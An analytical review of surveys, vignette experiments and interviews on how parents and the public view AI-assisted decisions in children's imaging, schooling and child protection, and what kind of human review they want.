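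These answers are consistent, because a doctor who is less accurate than the software can still catch some of its mistakes. If the software misses 5 fractures in 100 and the doctor misses 10 different ones, the two together could find all 100. The benefit shrinks if she also overrules the software when it is right. A parent may also want someone who can explain the result or take responsibility for it, and 75% thought the hospital should be responsible if AI working alone made a mistake. Parents may also fear that machines ignore what is unique about a patient, a possible reason that psychologists have tested in experiments.

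The survey had only two open questions, so it gives less insight into these reasons than the 2026 interviews with parents of chronically ill children. But a few respondents described the check they wanted. One suggested that the doctor make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's result and then look again if the two differ, which would protect against automation bias.

The survey's statements differ in whether the doctor or the AI reads the scan first. 73% agreed that AI should only check human judgement and not act on its own, which means the doctor reads the scan first and the software looks for mistakes. The 66% wanted a doctor to check a scan that AI might read better. A hospital could satisfy one preference without satisfying the other.

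The results on speed are harder to interpret. Most (79%) said they didn't mind how long a reading took, or if AI did it, as long as it was as accurate as possible. But 58% said they didn't mind whether AI or a person looked at the scan and just wanted the result as quickly as possible. At least 54 people agreed with both statements, which conflict on whether speed matters. Each statement also combines two ideas, time and who does the reading, as some questions in the national surveys do.

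Permission was a simpler question, and 71% wanted the hospital to ask before it used AI on their child's scans.

Agarwal and colleagues also cite the Sisk survey as showing that over 70% of parents were open to AI, but only if it was accurate and did not replace health professionals. Sisk and colleagues' article reports average scores instead of that percentage, and their questions about openness did not include those conditions. The 2020 survey is therefore weaker evidence that parents want human review than this citation suggests.

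### How children's answers differ

The same project gave young people a simplified version of the questionnaire. *How I would like AI used for my imaging* (Lee, Salami and colleagues, 2024) analysed 171 responses from people aged 6 to 23. Many respondents were adults, and the average age was 19, partly because the researchers also advertised through university student unions. The table shows the share who agreed or strongly agreed with each statement.

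| Statement | Parents and carers | Children and young people |
|---|---|---|
| AI would be more accurate than staff on bone X-rays | 64% | 43% |
| I would still prefer a doctor or nurse to check bone scans | 66% | 54% |
| I would still prefer a doctor or nurse to check cancer scans | 79% | 70% |
| AI should only check human judgement | 73% | 64% |
| The hospital should ask permission first | 71% | 64% |
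| Accuracy matters, however long it takes | 79% | 66% |
| I just want the results as quickly as possible | 58% | 44% |

Fewer of the young people than of the adults expected AI to be accurate, yet fewer of them wanted a human check. This is consistent with the idea that people want a check for reasons besides doubt about the machine. However, the adults agreed more often with every statement in the table, including the two about speed and accuracy that are in tension with each other, so they may simply have been more inclined to agree.

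Agarwal and colleagues compare average scores for the statement on accuracy and speed, which were 4.23 for adults and 3.41 for young people. The young people's score comes from Lee and colleagues, who seem to have swapped two averages. The individual answers in their table give an average of 3.89 for this statement, which reduces the gap from 0.82 to 0.34.

### Questionnaires in Romania, China and Turkey

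Berghea and colleagues surveyed 100 relatives, mostly parents, who brought children to three specialist hospitals in Romania during one week of December 2023. Unlike most surveyors, they asked about human-only decisions separately from human review. The relatives first chose whether treatment decisions should rest on AI alone, human reasoning alone, or both. Among those who had only finished high school, 54.5% chose human reasoning alone, compared with 43.9% of those with a university degree and 22.2% of those with a postgraduate degree.

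But about 90% of each of these groups considered it of the utmost importance that a person supervise or review medical decisions. This included the better-educated relatives, who were more willing to let AI take part. That difference in willingness is less certain than it looks from the percentages, because the groups were small (4 of 18 postgraduates compared with 12 of 22 high school graduates).

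The review that the relatives wanted also can't always happen in practice, because doctors and technicians can't review a decision if they don't know a machine made it. Berghea and colleagues point out that manufacturers already build automatic decisions into medical equipment, often without the doctor or technician knowing that AI is involved.

The relatives' most common worry about AI in medicine was errors, which 70.1% feared. In a later question about ethics, 52.6% reported this fear. The same people answered both questions within minutes, so the 17.5-point difference must come from how the questions presented the fear.

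For *Parents' understanding and attitudes toward the application of AI in pediatric healthcare*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) surveyed 200 relatives of children at a hospital in Fujian province, China. The questionnaire was completed by 185 of them, but the results on attitudes cover only the 146 who already knew that AI has uses in children's health care. Most of the other 39 had no more than a junior high school education. The researchers had in mind chatbots that parents consult themselves, such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, rather than software that reads scans for a doctor.

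In *Self-reported understanding and attitudes of healthcare workers and caregivers toward artificial intelligence*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 159 caregivers and 102 doctors and nurses at Fujian Children's Hospital similar questions about chatbots in the first half of 2026. The staff, who would have to check the AI, trusted its involvement in medical decisions less than the caregivers did (2.49 against 2.81 on a four-point scale), and more of them worried about misdiagnosis (80% against 57%).

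In *Parents’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Supported Pediatric Healthcare Services*, Akoglu and Simsek (2026) reached 71 parents in Turkey through messaging apps. The table compares the four surveys’ questions on human involvement and errors.

| Survey | Question on human involvement | Question on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Berghea and colleagues | How important is it that a person supervises or reviews medical decisions? About 90% said of the utmost importance | What do you fear about AI in medicine? Errors: 70.1% |
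| Huang and colleagues | "Do you think that AI will be able to replace doctors in the future?" No: 91.1% | What are the main disadvantages of AI? Inaccuracy and misdiagnosis: 52% |
| Chen and colleagues | Can AI replace children's health care staff? No: 83% | What are the disadvantages of AI? Inaccuracy and misdiagnosis: 57.2% |
| Akoglu and Simsek | None on supervision or review | What worries you about computer-aided programs? Making mistakes: 4.2% |

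The two Chinese survey questions about whether AI will replace doctors measure what parents expect, not what they want. A parent may expect doctors to disappear and hate the idea, or think AI will never replace them and have no view on whether a doctor should check its advice. The surveys' questions about blame are more relevant to human review. Unclear responsibility after a misdiagnosis troubled 44.5% of relatives in 2025 and 59.7% of caregivers in 2026, but the two groups came from different hospitals, so the increase may not be a trend.

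Only 3 of the 71 Turkish parents mentioned mistakes. Turkish parents are unlikely to be so much less afraid of errors than Romanian or Chinese parents. The Chinese researchers gave parents a list on which they could tick misdiagnosis, while the Turkish parents seem to have answered in their own words, and about computer programs in general. They mentioned fraud and stolen data. Many parents may recognise misdiagnosis as a fear when they see it on a list but not bring it up themselves.

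The Turkish parents' other answers are contradictory. Of the 71 parents, 60.6% said that hospitals should not use AI, but 73.2% said yes to "Should AI robots perform interventions on children in hospitals?", so at least 24 must have given both answers. Similarly, 70.4% said that AI robots in hospitals increase trust, while 62% said that AI in hospitals decreases their own trust.

Akoglu and Simsek suggest that parents may have imagined the robots working under human supervision. This is possible, but they did not ask about supervision, so they could not confirm it. The parents may also have pictured a toy-like robot that distracts a frightened child, since several of them suggested such uses elsewhere in the questionnaire.

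### Why the margin of error misleads

For a share *p* of *n* people drawn at random, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Of 146 British adults, 66% wanted a doctor or nurse to check bone scans. If the 146 were a random sample, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, so the true figure would probably lie between 58% and 74%.

Agarwal and colleagues recruited respondents by emailing schools and advertising on Twitter, on the parents' forum Mumsnet, and through the Brittle Bone Society, a charity for people whose bones break easily. Anyone who saw the link could answer, so the sample was not random, and people with a grievance or a strong interest in the subject had more reason to respond.

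Of the 146 adults, 65 said that an X-ray reading had at first missed a fracture in their child or a child they often care for. They made up 79% of those who reported a fracture, whereas emergency clinicians are thought to miss between 5% and 19% of fractures. Among these 65 people, 86% expected AI to be more accurate than staff, compared with 46% of the other 81. If people with a missed fracture had made up 5% of the sample instead of 45%, the overall share expecting AI to be more accurate would have been about 48% instead of 64%.

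This 16-point change is twice the margin of error and comes from a single peculiarity of the sample. Collecting a hundred times as many answers through the same channels would reduce the margin to less than one point but wouldn't remove the distortion. Agarwal and colleagues don't break down the 66% in this way, so it could be too high or too low.

Recruiting in clinics misses families who avoid doctors and overrepresents those who visit often. In Romania, the relatives received the questionnaire while seeing the doctors who were running the study. A mother whose child is about to be examined may hesitate to tell the doctor's team that a machine could do the job without supervision, so the 90% in favour of human review may be somewhat inflated.

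*Perceptions of artificial intelligence assisted care for children with a respiratory complaint* surveyed caregivers in a children's emergency department. Of the 279 approached, 254 (91%) took part, so the few who refused can't have changed the results much. Among participants, 93.5% wanted to know if AI was being used in their child's care. However, families in an emergency department may not resemble families at home, and a high response rate doesn't correct for that.

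In a household survey in Chicago, 77.5% of 1,620 parents were comfortable with computer programs interpreting X-rays, and 63% were concerned about diagnostic errors, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Most parents OK with AI in pediatric emergency care, small study finds*. *Most Parents Welcome Use of AI in Pediatric Emergency Department* (2022), an announcement by Lurie Children's, the hospital that ran the survey, reports greater reservations among Black parents and younger parents. In a British survey on imaging, 70% of Black respondents expected AI to be more accurate than staff, compared with 60% of white respondents, but only 23 respondents were Black.

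## Experiments on who decides and who reviews

In the British imaging survey, many parents and carers expected software to read X-rays better than doctors do but still wanted a doctor to check. Everyone read the same statements, so the survey couldn't measure how much the doctor's check improved people's opinion of the procedure. A vignette experiment can measure this because researchers write versions of a short invented case that differ in one feature, then randomly choose which version each person reads.

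Suppose 400 parents read about a girl whose scan shows a fracture. Half read that software made the diagnosis, half that a doctor did, and all of them rate the procedure from 1 to 7. Because chance decides who reads what, the two halves should contain about the same mix of anxious and trusting parents. The effect of having a doctor is then simply

effect = (mean rating with a doctor) − (mean rating with software)

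Both versions of an experiment have to give the same diagnosis, because people tend to see a procedure as fairer when it gives them the result they want. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) warn in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that this bias has hidden the effects of safeguards in earlier research. Mok and Nanda (2023) avoided it in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* by comparing reactions to identical assessments, and people still thought less of those from an algorithm.

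### Four ways to admit a pupil

*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) reports an experiment with 1,598 American adults from Mechanical Turk, the website that Sisk and colleagues used. Each person read about three public decisions: where the police should search people for weapons, which applicants a school should admit, and where the government should settle refugees. In the school case, the admissions board needs to know how likely each applicant is to graduate.

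The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four procedures, which applied in all three cases. After each case, people rated how fair the procedure was and how accurate they thought its estimate would be. They never learned whom the school admitted, so the outcome could not affect their ratings.

| Procedure | What people read | Mean fairness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only decision | A person analyses the case and decides | 4.89 |
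| Software with a full check | Software assesses the case, a person always makes a separate analysis, and the person decides | 5.20 |
| Software with occasional checks | The decision usually rests on the software alone, and a person sometimes makes a separate analysis | 4.84 |
| Solely automated decision | Software decides and nobody can override it | 4.64 |

Participants rated software with a full human check highest, ahead of a human-only decision. This counts against reading the surveys as a demand to remove software, since participants preferred to keep it and add a person. They also rated software with occasional checks about as fair as a human-only decision (the small difference could easily be chance). The UK regulator's draft guidance is stricter about spot checks.

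Hermstrüwer and Langenbach call the preference for a full check strong, which seems to overstate it. If we randomly picked one person who read about the full check and one who read about the solely automated decision, the first would have given the higher rating about 60% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if there were no preference. Even the solely automated decision scored above the midpoint of the scale.

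The accuracy ratings give a clue to the reasons. The researchers used regression to compare people who thought their procedures equally accurate. This reduced the advantage of the full check over the human-only decision from 0.25 points to 0.11, so more than half of it seems to come from a belief that two assessments are more accurate than one. The penalty for the solely automated decision hardly moved, from 0.25 points to 0.21. People who disliked that procedure mostly disliked something other than its expected errors. (This is weaker evidence than the random comparison, because people gave the accuracy rating just after the fairness rating, and may have called a procedure accurate because they liked it.)

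The full check is also the only procedure in which every case gets two analyses, so people may have favored it for its thoroughness rather than for the presence of a person. A fifth version, with two independent programs, would have separated these explanations.

### Who should review a complaint

All of that concerns a person who takes part before the decision. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues studied what people want afterwards. They asked people to imagine that an algorithm had made a decision that significantly affected them, and to say how they would want it reviewed. The options varied in who or what carried out the review, how the reviewer worked (including whether the person affected could take part) and how long the review took.

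The main part of the study was a choice-based conjoint, the same kind of exercise as the UK government's on data sharing. A person may have to choose, for example, between a slow review by a human and a quick one by an algorithm. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much weight each feature carries. In the simplest version, the appeal of a review is

*U* = *aH* + *bP* − *cT*

where *H* is 1 if a human does the review and 0 if an algorithm does, *P* is 1 if the person affected can take part and 0 if not, and *T* is the wait in weeks. The larger the gap in *U* between two reviews, the more often people choose the better one. The ratio *a*/*c* is then the number of extra weeks that people would wait to get a human. If *a* were 1.2 and *c* were 0.4, to take invented numbers, they would wait three weeks longer.

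People preferred human review to automated review, and they also preferred to take part and to get the result soon. When Lyons and her colleagues separately asked which process was fairest, people again chose a human reviewer and a chance to participate. A school that has a second teacher re-mark an essay without involving the family therefore provides human review, but only part of what these people wanted.

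People called this process the fairest partly because it gave them a chance to have their situation fully and accurately understood, involved a human, and treated them with dignity. These are reasons a supporter of human review would hope for. But people also thought it gave them the best chance of a favourable outcome, and they could want a particular reviewer for that reason even if the original decision was right.

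In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) followed this up with the theory that people see a human reviewer as easier to influence than an algorithm. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. People also valued interaction with the reviewer because it let them influence the reviewer and make sure they were understood. The first result is a correlation, because nobody can assign a desire for control at random, but it fits the theory.

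Parents can influence a human reviewer by pointing out an error or simply by pressing their case. A mother may show the teacher that the scanner lost the last page of her son's essay, or she may be so articulate and persistent that the teacher gives in. If the dispute is over a school place, giving in to her means another child loses one. It is not unreasonable for parents to want a human because humans can be persuaded, but a system that satisfied all these parents would favour the more persuasive ones.

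### Does the offer of a human make a procedure seem fairer?

*What's the Appeal?* compares reviews with one another. Yurrita and colleagues point out that this is a separate question from whether people think better of an algorithmic decision because a review exists at all. They mention an earlier test by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which no appeal design made people think the decision was fairer.

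Yurrita and colleagues gave 267 people a description of how an algorithm decides on loans. They varied whether the loan was for a holiday or a home, and whether the description included an explanation, human oversight (a person who looks for the algorithm's mistakes and corrects them) and a right to contest the decision. The right to contest made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel more fairly informed. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had either effect, and it may even have made the process seem less consistent and more biased.

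This looks like a contradiction of the school admissions experiment, but it may partly be a matter of numbers. With *n* people in each of two groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about

2.8 × √(2/*n*)

standard deviations. If half of the 267 people read about human oversight and half did not, that is 0.34. Using the standard deviation that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assume in their own calculations, the gap between a full check and a solely automated decision was 0.36, and the gap between occasional checks and a solely automated decision was only 0.13. The loan experiment would probably have detected an effect of the first size, but would have missed one of the second about four times in five. So it gives some reason to doubt that a human safety net impresses people much, and almost no reason to think that it makes no difference.

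People's reactions may also depend on who the human is. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with 223 people, in which judgements of fairness depended on who the decision-maker was, because that changed how able and principled people thought the decision-maker was. A promise of human review may reassure a parent who pictures an experienced teacher but alarm one who pictures an overloaded temporary worker.

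### The fear that a machine ignores what is unusual

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why people resist machine decisions, and these suggest different safeguards. Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge argued in 2019 that people see themselves as unusual and expect a machine to treat them as average. They called this uniqueness neglect, and parents raise much the same worry in interviews.

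In one experiment, researchers offered students a free assessment of their stress levels. Some students read that a doctor would do it and others that a computer would, with about the same record of accuracy. About 40% of those offered the doctor signed up, compared with 26% of those offered the computer. These figures measure students' actual choices rather than ratings on a seven-point scale.

Other experiments in the series tested the explanation. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the machine's care as personalised, when the care was for someone other than the participant, or when the machine only supported a doctor who made the decision.

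If this explanation is right, a mother who disputes her son's reading group needs a reviewer who knows him or can get to know him, rather than a stranger who sees only his score. Software that took his circumstances into account might satisfy her without any human review, but the school would have to give it more information about him, which many parents object to.

It also predicts that checking the whole system for bias will not satisfy her. Newman, Fast and Harmon made this point about decisions on employees in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*: an algorithm can remove bias between groups and still seem unfair because it reduces people to what it can measure. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) found similar complaints about generalisation and indignity in the three experiments of *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. They also found that the style of explanation mattered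 mainly to people who saw several styles. A parent normally gets one letter with one explanation, so changing its style may achieve little.

### Loss of confidence after a mistake

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey offered a different explanation in *Algorithm aversion*, a 2015 article. Their participants chose whether to rely on forecasts from a statistical model or from a person, usually themselves, and earned more money if the forecasts were accurate. One task was to forecast how well business students would do. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

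In 2018 the same researchers found that people were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its predictions. Participants had to predict how real high school students had scored on a maths test, a task similar to England's attempt to calculate exam grades in 2020. Roughly a third chose to use the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with roughly three quarters when they could adjust them a little. The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered, so people seem to have been won over by having some control, however slight.

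This explanation predicts that parents will accept software until they see it fail, and that they will come back to it if they can correct its output. But in the experiment, the people who adjusted the output were the ones with money at stake. In a school, teachers can normally make adjustments but parents can't, and the teacher's control may not reassure them. The closest equivalent for parents would be a right to correct the facts the software uses, such as an attendance record that counts a hospital stay as truancy.

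Evidence also conflicts on whether people forgive humans more easily than algorithms. According to the literature review in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people lose trust in algorithms faster than in humans after an error, however serious it is. But Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, found that the same mistake damaged legitimacy more when a human made it than when an algorithm did. These findings may be compatible because trust and legitimacy are different judgements. A forecaster who has watched a model fail wants a better tool, whereas someone who reads about an official's mistake may think the official should have known better. The imaging survey fits the second pattern, since adults who reported that staff had missed a child's fracture had much more faith in AI than the other respondents.

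Loss of confidence can't be the whole explanation, because some people in that survey trusted the software more than the doctor and still wanted the doctor's check.

### Being heard

The central claim of research on fair procedure, which began long before AI, is that people care how an authority treats them as well as what it decides. The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler did most to establish this. In a 1990 experiment, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a work target. Some students could state their views before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when their views could no longer change it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

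If this holds for parents, a meeting with the school should help even if the mark stays the same, and a letter saying "a member of staff has reviewed this decision" should not help much. It is also a reason for caution about every fairness rating in this section, because a benefit office could raise its ratings by listening politely to families without changing anything.

In a 2018 experiment, Min Kyung Lee described decisions about people's work made by either a manager or an algorithm. People thought the two equally fair for assigning and scheduling work. They thought the algorithm less fair for hiring and evaluating employees, because they thought it lacked intuition and could not make subjective judgements. By analogy, this suggests that parents would most want to be heard when software makes subjective judgements. They should mind software that marks a multiple-choice test much less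 than software that marks an essay or judges a pupil's behaviour. The English survey of parents can't be used to test this, because it asked about "assessment, marking and feedback" together.

Martin and Waldman found that safeguards such as a human in the loop increased legitimacy most when the stakes were high, as in parole, policing and health care. This suggests that a human check should matter more to parents in decisions about child protection than in decisions about reading groups. The loan experiment found no effect of stakes, but it compared only loans, for a holiday or for a home.

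The three explanations are compatible, and a conversation with a teacher who knows the boy and can change his group would address all of them. They have different implications when the school can offer only part of that. A quick re-mark by a stranger might correct a mistake, but the mother would not be heard and the marker would not know her son's circumstances. In a sympathetic meeting with somebody who can't change the mark, she could explain those circumstances and be heard, but any mistake would remain uncorrected.

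### When people prefer the machine

Several experiments suggest the opposite. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports that American consumers preferred an algorithm to a human in a range of scenarios, and that cost, speed and accuracy strongly affected their choice. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, a summary of the findings, adds that access to private information made no meaningful difference. Participants were choosing a service for themselves and were told the advantages of each option, whereas a family under investigation doesn't choose its investigator and gains little from a cheaper investigation.

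Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe other examples closer to public decisions. Marcinkowski and colleagues found that students considered university admissions by an algorithm fairer and less biased than admissions by a human committee. Nagtegaal found that public employees preferred a human for complex tasks and an algorithm for simple ones. In an experiment by Miller and Keiser, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when shown a picture suggesting that the local police force had few Black officers.

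The last result matters for families because particular people carry out any human review. Only a minority of Black parents in the British data linkage survey trusted the police with linked records. The rest may see little value in having an officer check the computer's output, and some might prefer the computer's judgment to the officer's.

### From borrowers and employees to parents

None of these experiments specifically recruited parents. Some participants must have had children, but they answered as borrowers, employees, patients, forecasters or members of the public. The school admissions scenario and the maths scores are the closest cases to decisions about a child. Albach and Wright asked, for several fields including child protective services, whether it was fair for an algorithm to use particular facts about people. Participants cared most about whether the fact made the decision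 more accurate. This finding concerns what goes into a risk score and provides little evidence about who should check it.

In Longoni's experiments, resistance to automation disappeared when the patient was someone else. That finding may not apply to parents, because the other patient was described as an average person and few parents think of their child that way. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked people whether they wanted a procedure for decisions about themselves and for decisions about the public, and found no apparent difference. Neither study covers decisions about someone close to the participant, such as their child. A researcher could test this by giving parents a single vignette about a disputed grade and randomly varying whether the pupil is their own child or somebody else's.

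A vignette also leaves out any ongoing relationship between the person appealing and the reviewer. A participant who imagines appealing a lender's decision risks nothing by complaining, but a mother who challenges a mark may worry that the teacher will hold it against her son for the rest of the year. If a social worker reviews a score that the same office gave her family, she may be afraid to complain at all. For such parents, the personal contact that made human review attractive in these experiments could be a reason to avoid it.

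## Interviews with parents

In interviews and group discussions, parents talk about teachers, doctors and social workers they know, whereas people in the experiments judged reviewers they would never meet. Researchers can also ask parents what sort of human reviewer they have in mind. Most of these studies involve only 20 to 40 parents, but they help to explain why someone who wants a human to check an X-ray might dread the person who checks a child protection score.

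### Children overlooked and children watched

*Algorithms in the public domain* (Das, 2023) describes the hopes and fears of 30 parents in England about automated decisions by public bodies. Das, a media researcher at the University of Surrey, found the parents through local Facebook buy-and-sell groups. Half were fathers, and a quarter came from minority ethnic backgrounds.

The interviewer asked parents to "think aloud" as they went online on their own devices, explaining what they saw and why they thought it appeared. She avoided the word "algorithm" unless a parent used it first. Thinking aloud works well for discussing search results or a news feed, but parents can't open a grading algorithm or a police database on their phones, so their comments about public decisions were mostly about what they imagined. Some had very young children and were talking about events more than ten years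 away.

Some parents feared that software would overlook their child. Nandini, whose two children both have special educational needs, thought that automated grading would miss the strengths of her daughter, who has middle ear deafness. Rijula, an Indian mother of two, worried that software trained on other people's experiences would misjudge her son when he applied for a job or tried to buy a house. Others feared that the wrong people would monitor their child, or that the monitoring would start too early and last too long.

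Liam, who called himself middle class and white, worried more about other people's children than his own. He reasoned that police software fed with data from poor areas would direct officers towards ethnic minorities. He thought that if his son and a Black friend misbehaved together, the police might arrest only the friend.

A human check would help Nandini's daughter more than it would help this friend. A teacher who knows the girl can correct a grade that misses her strengths. But an officer who checks the alert about the friend may find it accurate, because the boy did misbehave. Still, it is unfair that the police were watching him and not Liam's son.

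### The "additional comments box"

Nandini wanted automated systems to include "an additional comments box", where somebody could explain what was different about a child. Das interprets this as a hope for transparency and accountability, as well as a way for staff to override errors. In *Parents talking algorithms*, a later piece about her book, Das points out that the box is still an "optional extra". She suggests that parents may ask for so little because they have given up on changing the whole system.

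The box on the school's form would let a parent be heard before the decision, but the school could add it without changing any grades.

Das also criticises the distinction most of the parents drew between people and algorithms. Bert, a software engineer with a one-year-old son, complained that an algorithm "can't understand how hard that child's worked" and wanted some human oversight. Das objects that people choose to automate, and that algorithms shape many decisions that people appear to make themselves. A parent who asks only for a human at the end of the process does not question the people who picked the data and set the threshold for concern.

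The criticism fits Bert better than Nandini. When Nandini asked for the comments box, she described the algorithm as the work of "an Oxford educated man, a middle class white man" who had not allowed for exceptions. She knew a person had designed it and wanted a different person to have a say. Bert's distinction also makes some sense, because a parent can ask a teacher to reconsider a mark but can rarely find the committee that bought the software.

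### Prediction before anything has happened

*Pre-problem families* (Edwards, Gillies and colleagues, 2024) reports what parents thought of predicting which families will have problems. The researchers, who also commissioned the NatCen survey of parents, held nine online group discussions with 36 parents and interviewed 23 others individually. Each group brought together similar parents, such as Black mothers, lone mothers, fathers or parents of disabled children. All 23 parents interviewed individually had been in contact with family services, which ranged from help with parenting to the removal of a child.

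Parents mostly accepted software that finds families who are in difficulty now. One mother said, "If you're struggling it's probably good to be flagged up", and assumed that nothing more would happen to a flagged family that needed no help. One member of a group of lone mothers also approved of using data to decide where to put playgrounds and social clubs.

The parents were much less comfortable with forecasts about a particular family. One mother said that after any event there might be "a million different ways that things then play out". Another, who had a lot of contact with services when she was young, complained that debts drop off a person's record after six years while social services keep their records for life. A father thought that repeatedly asking parents whether they were all right could make them doubt themselves, even if they were doing better than their own parents had.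 He also expected the software to miss neglect in families where one parent was a dentist and the other a lecturer.

Edwards and colleagues sum up a recurrent theme as "the past is not predictive", which is too strong if taken literally. One father said more accurately that "you could be right, but you could be massively wrong". Suppose that 20 in 100 families with a certain kind of record later have a child taken into care, compared with 1 in 100 other families. The record is then quite predictive for the group, but if social workers visit all 100 families with that record, 80 of the visits are to families who would not have had a child taken into care.

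A forecast is also harder for a person to review than a diagnosis. A radiologist who doubts the software can look at the same X-ray again. A social worker can check that the records are correct and that the family is coping, but a family that is coping today does not prove the forecast wrong. The researchers' recommendations reflect this difficulty. They want parents to have enforceable rights to see their data and get errors corrected quickly, and they want independent reviewers to publish regularly how accurate the models are, but they do not ask for a person to check each score.

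The way the researchers led the discussions may have affected what parents said. They say that parents often drifted back to discussing families with current problems because prediction seemed incomprehensible or even dystopian. But the example scenario in the article describes such families, with truancy, unemployment and domestic abuse, so it may have encouraged the drift. The researchers also asked what should happen if families did not want help, and whether it mattered that councils received money for every family they identified. These questions drew attention to objections, whereas the NatCen survey had given parents mainly the promoters' reasons. This difference probably explains some of the contrast between the approval in the survey and the scepticism in the discussions.

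### Other people's families

Some parents had no objection because they didn't expect the software to flag them. 5Rights Foundation's *Do parents trust how data about their family is linked together?*, an essay from the same project, quotes a discussion among managers and coordinators in voluntary organisations. One of them said "none of it worries me at all" and mentioned the adage about having nothing to hide. White parents and parents in professional jobs were more likely to see data linkage as a legitimate way to protect children in "other" families.

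These parents were in effect agreeing on behalf of someone else. Liam also assumed that the software would pick out families unlike his own, but concluded that this was unfair to them. The managers' view, though, drew partly on their work with families who needed support. One of them thought that a central set of records would help those families get the right support at the right time.

Black parents with professional jobs did not have the same confidence. One who had grown up in Africa worried that people would judge their British-born children by the spelling of their names, and that this could affect even the children's school grades. Some other professional parents were also unhappy. Lynne, who was in one of the groups for professional parents, was "horrified" to learn that agencies shared records without asking.

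### Records that parents cannot correct

*Red flags! Parents' Perspectives on data led policy and practice*, a third account from the project, reports that half of the 23 parents interviewed individually had at some point faced a child protection referral. Several described records that left out a crucial fact. Diane's file showed missed medical appointments, which triggered a formal child protection investigation. The hospital had cancelled the appointments, but nobody had recorded that. A social work report described Tracey's son as being outside with no shoes and his coat open, but did not mention that he had been playing on a trampoline.

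The researchers attribute many of these encounters to linked data. But staff wrote the notes, and nothing in the parents' accounts shows that software, rather than staff, decided to investigate. The accounts are therefore better evidence about bad records than about algorithms. They are still relevant to human review, because a reviewer who reads the same file is likely to make the same mistake. To find the errors, someone would have had to call the hospital and ask what the boy was doing.

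Lenna's daughter spent 18 months in local authority care before many failings by professionals came to light. The child's record kept the original allegation but did not mention the failings. Lenna worried that a new mental health nurse would read the "red flags" before meeting the family, yet other parents want professionals like this nurse to check automated decisions.

One mother did get something like Nandini's comments box. Edwards and colleagues report that staff told her the law did not let them delete a false entry about her child, but they added entries saying it was wrong. She still described such old data as being "there like a stain". The corrections would presumably have no effect on a risk model that counts only the original entry.

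Five of the 23 parents had formally requested their own data. All five said that the institutions had blocked or refused them, and the most persistent got heavily redacted copies.

### Staying away from services

Five mothers said they had avoided a service because they expected it to share and misinterpret their information. Two had held back from going to hospital, one had taken her child out of school to teach the child at home, and one had gone without mental health support. Another interviewee, Tanya, said that parents on dozens of online forums warn each other not to ask for help. Two of the project's articles quote this remark, but it is one person's account.

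Avoiding doctors could also distort the data used to train the models. In a hypothetical group of 100 mothers with depression, 10 have a child who later comes to harm. If all 100 see a doctor, the records show a risk of 10%. If half of the other 90 stay away out of fear, but the 10 still appear in the records because their crises are too serious to hide, the records show 10 cases among 55 mothers, or 18%. A model trained on these records would give the next mother who asks for help a higher risk score.

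If the families in most danger are the ones who stay away from services, the model makes the opposite error and gives low scores to the children it is supposed to find. Avoidance can also count against a family, because a mother who misses appointments out of fear of the hospital creates the same record that got Diane into trouble. Edwards and colleagues also describe a scoring system, proposed by Liverpool City Council and the data company Sentinel Partners, in which "multiple schools" was a warning sign. Under such a system, a mother who moved her son from a school she distrusted could raise her family's score.

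### When parents distrust the caseworker

Most parents in the British discussion groups had used only the services that all families use. They generally regarded public sector workers as reputable and well trained, and were suspicious of technology companies. Many parents interviewed individually complained of judgemental workers and false allegations. Parents with a complaint may have been more likely to volunteer for an interview, but it is also possible that people who have never depended on human review have the most confidence in it.

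Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) explain in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* that child protection agencies in the United States use predictive risk models mostly to help staff decide which families to investigate and how. At the time, no agency let a model make the decision by itself. American parents therefore already had the human involvement that many people in surveys ask for.

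*Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) reports on workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare services, agency employees and service providers. It found that participants' distrust of the existing system was an important reason for their discomfort with algorithms. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) summarises the more specific complaints. Participants questioned biased data, missing context and the "black box" nature of the software, disliked its focus on families' deficits, and worried about how it would affect caseworkers' decisions.

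The workshops in *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* also tested how an agency might offer help, according to slides by Chouldechova (2020), one of the researchers. Participants approved of offering young mothers home visits. But they saw it as a threat to tell a mother that women like her had a 1 in 5 chance of losing their child, and as a bigger threat if the figure was 4 in 5. They opposed any mention of a statistical tool in these offers.

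Brown and colleagues recommend greater transparency and better communication to make people more comfortable, but telling mothers about the score may well make them less comfortable. Telling them is more honest, but an agency that wanted only to make mothers comfortable would offer the visits without mentioning the score.

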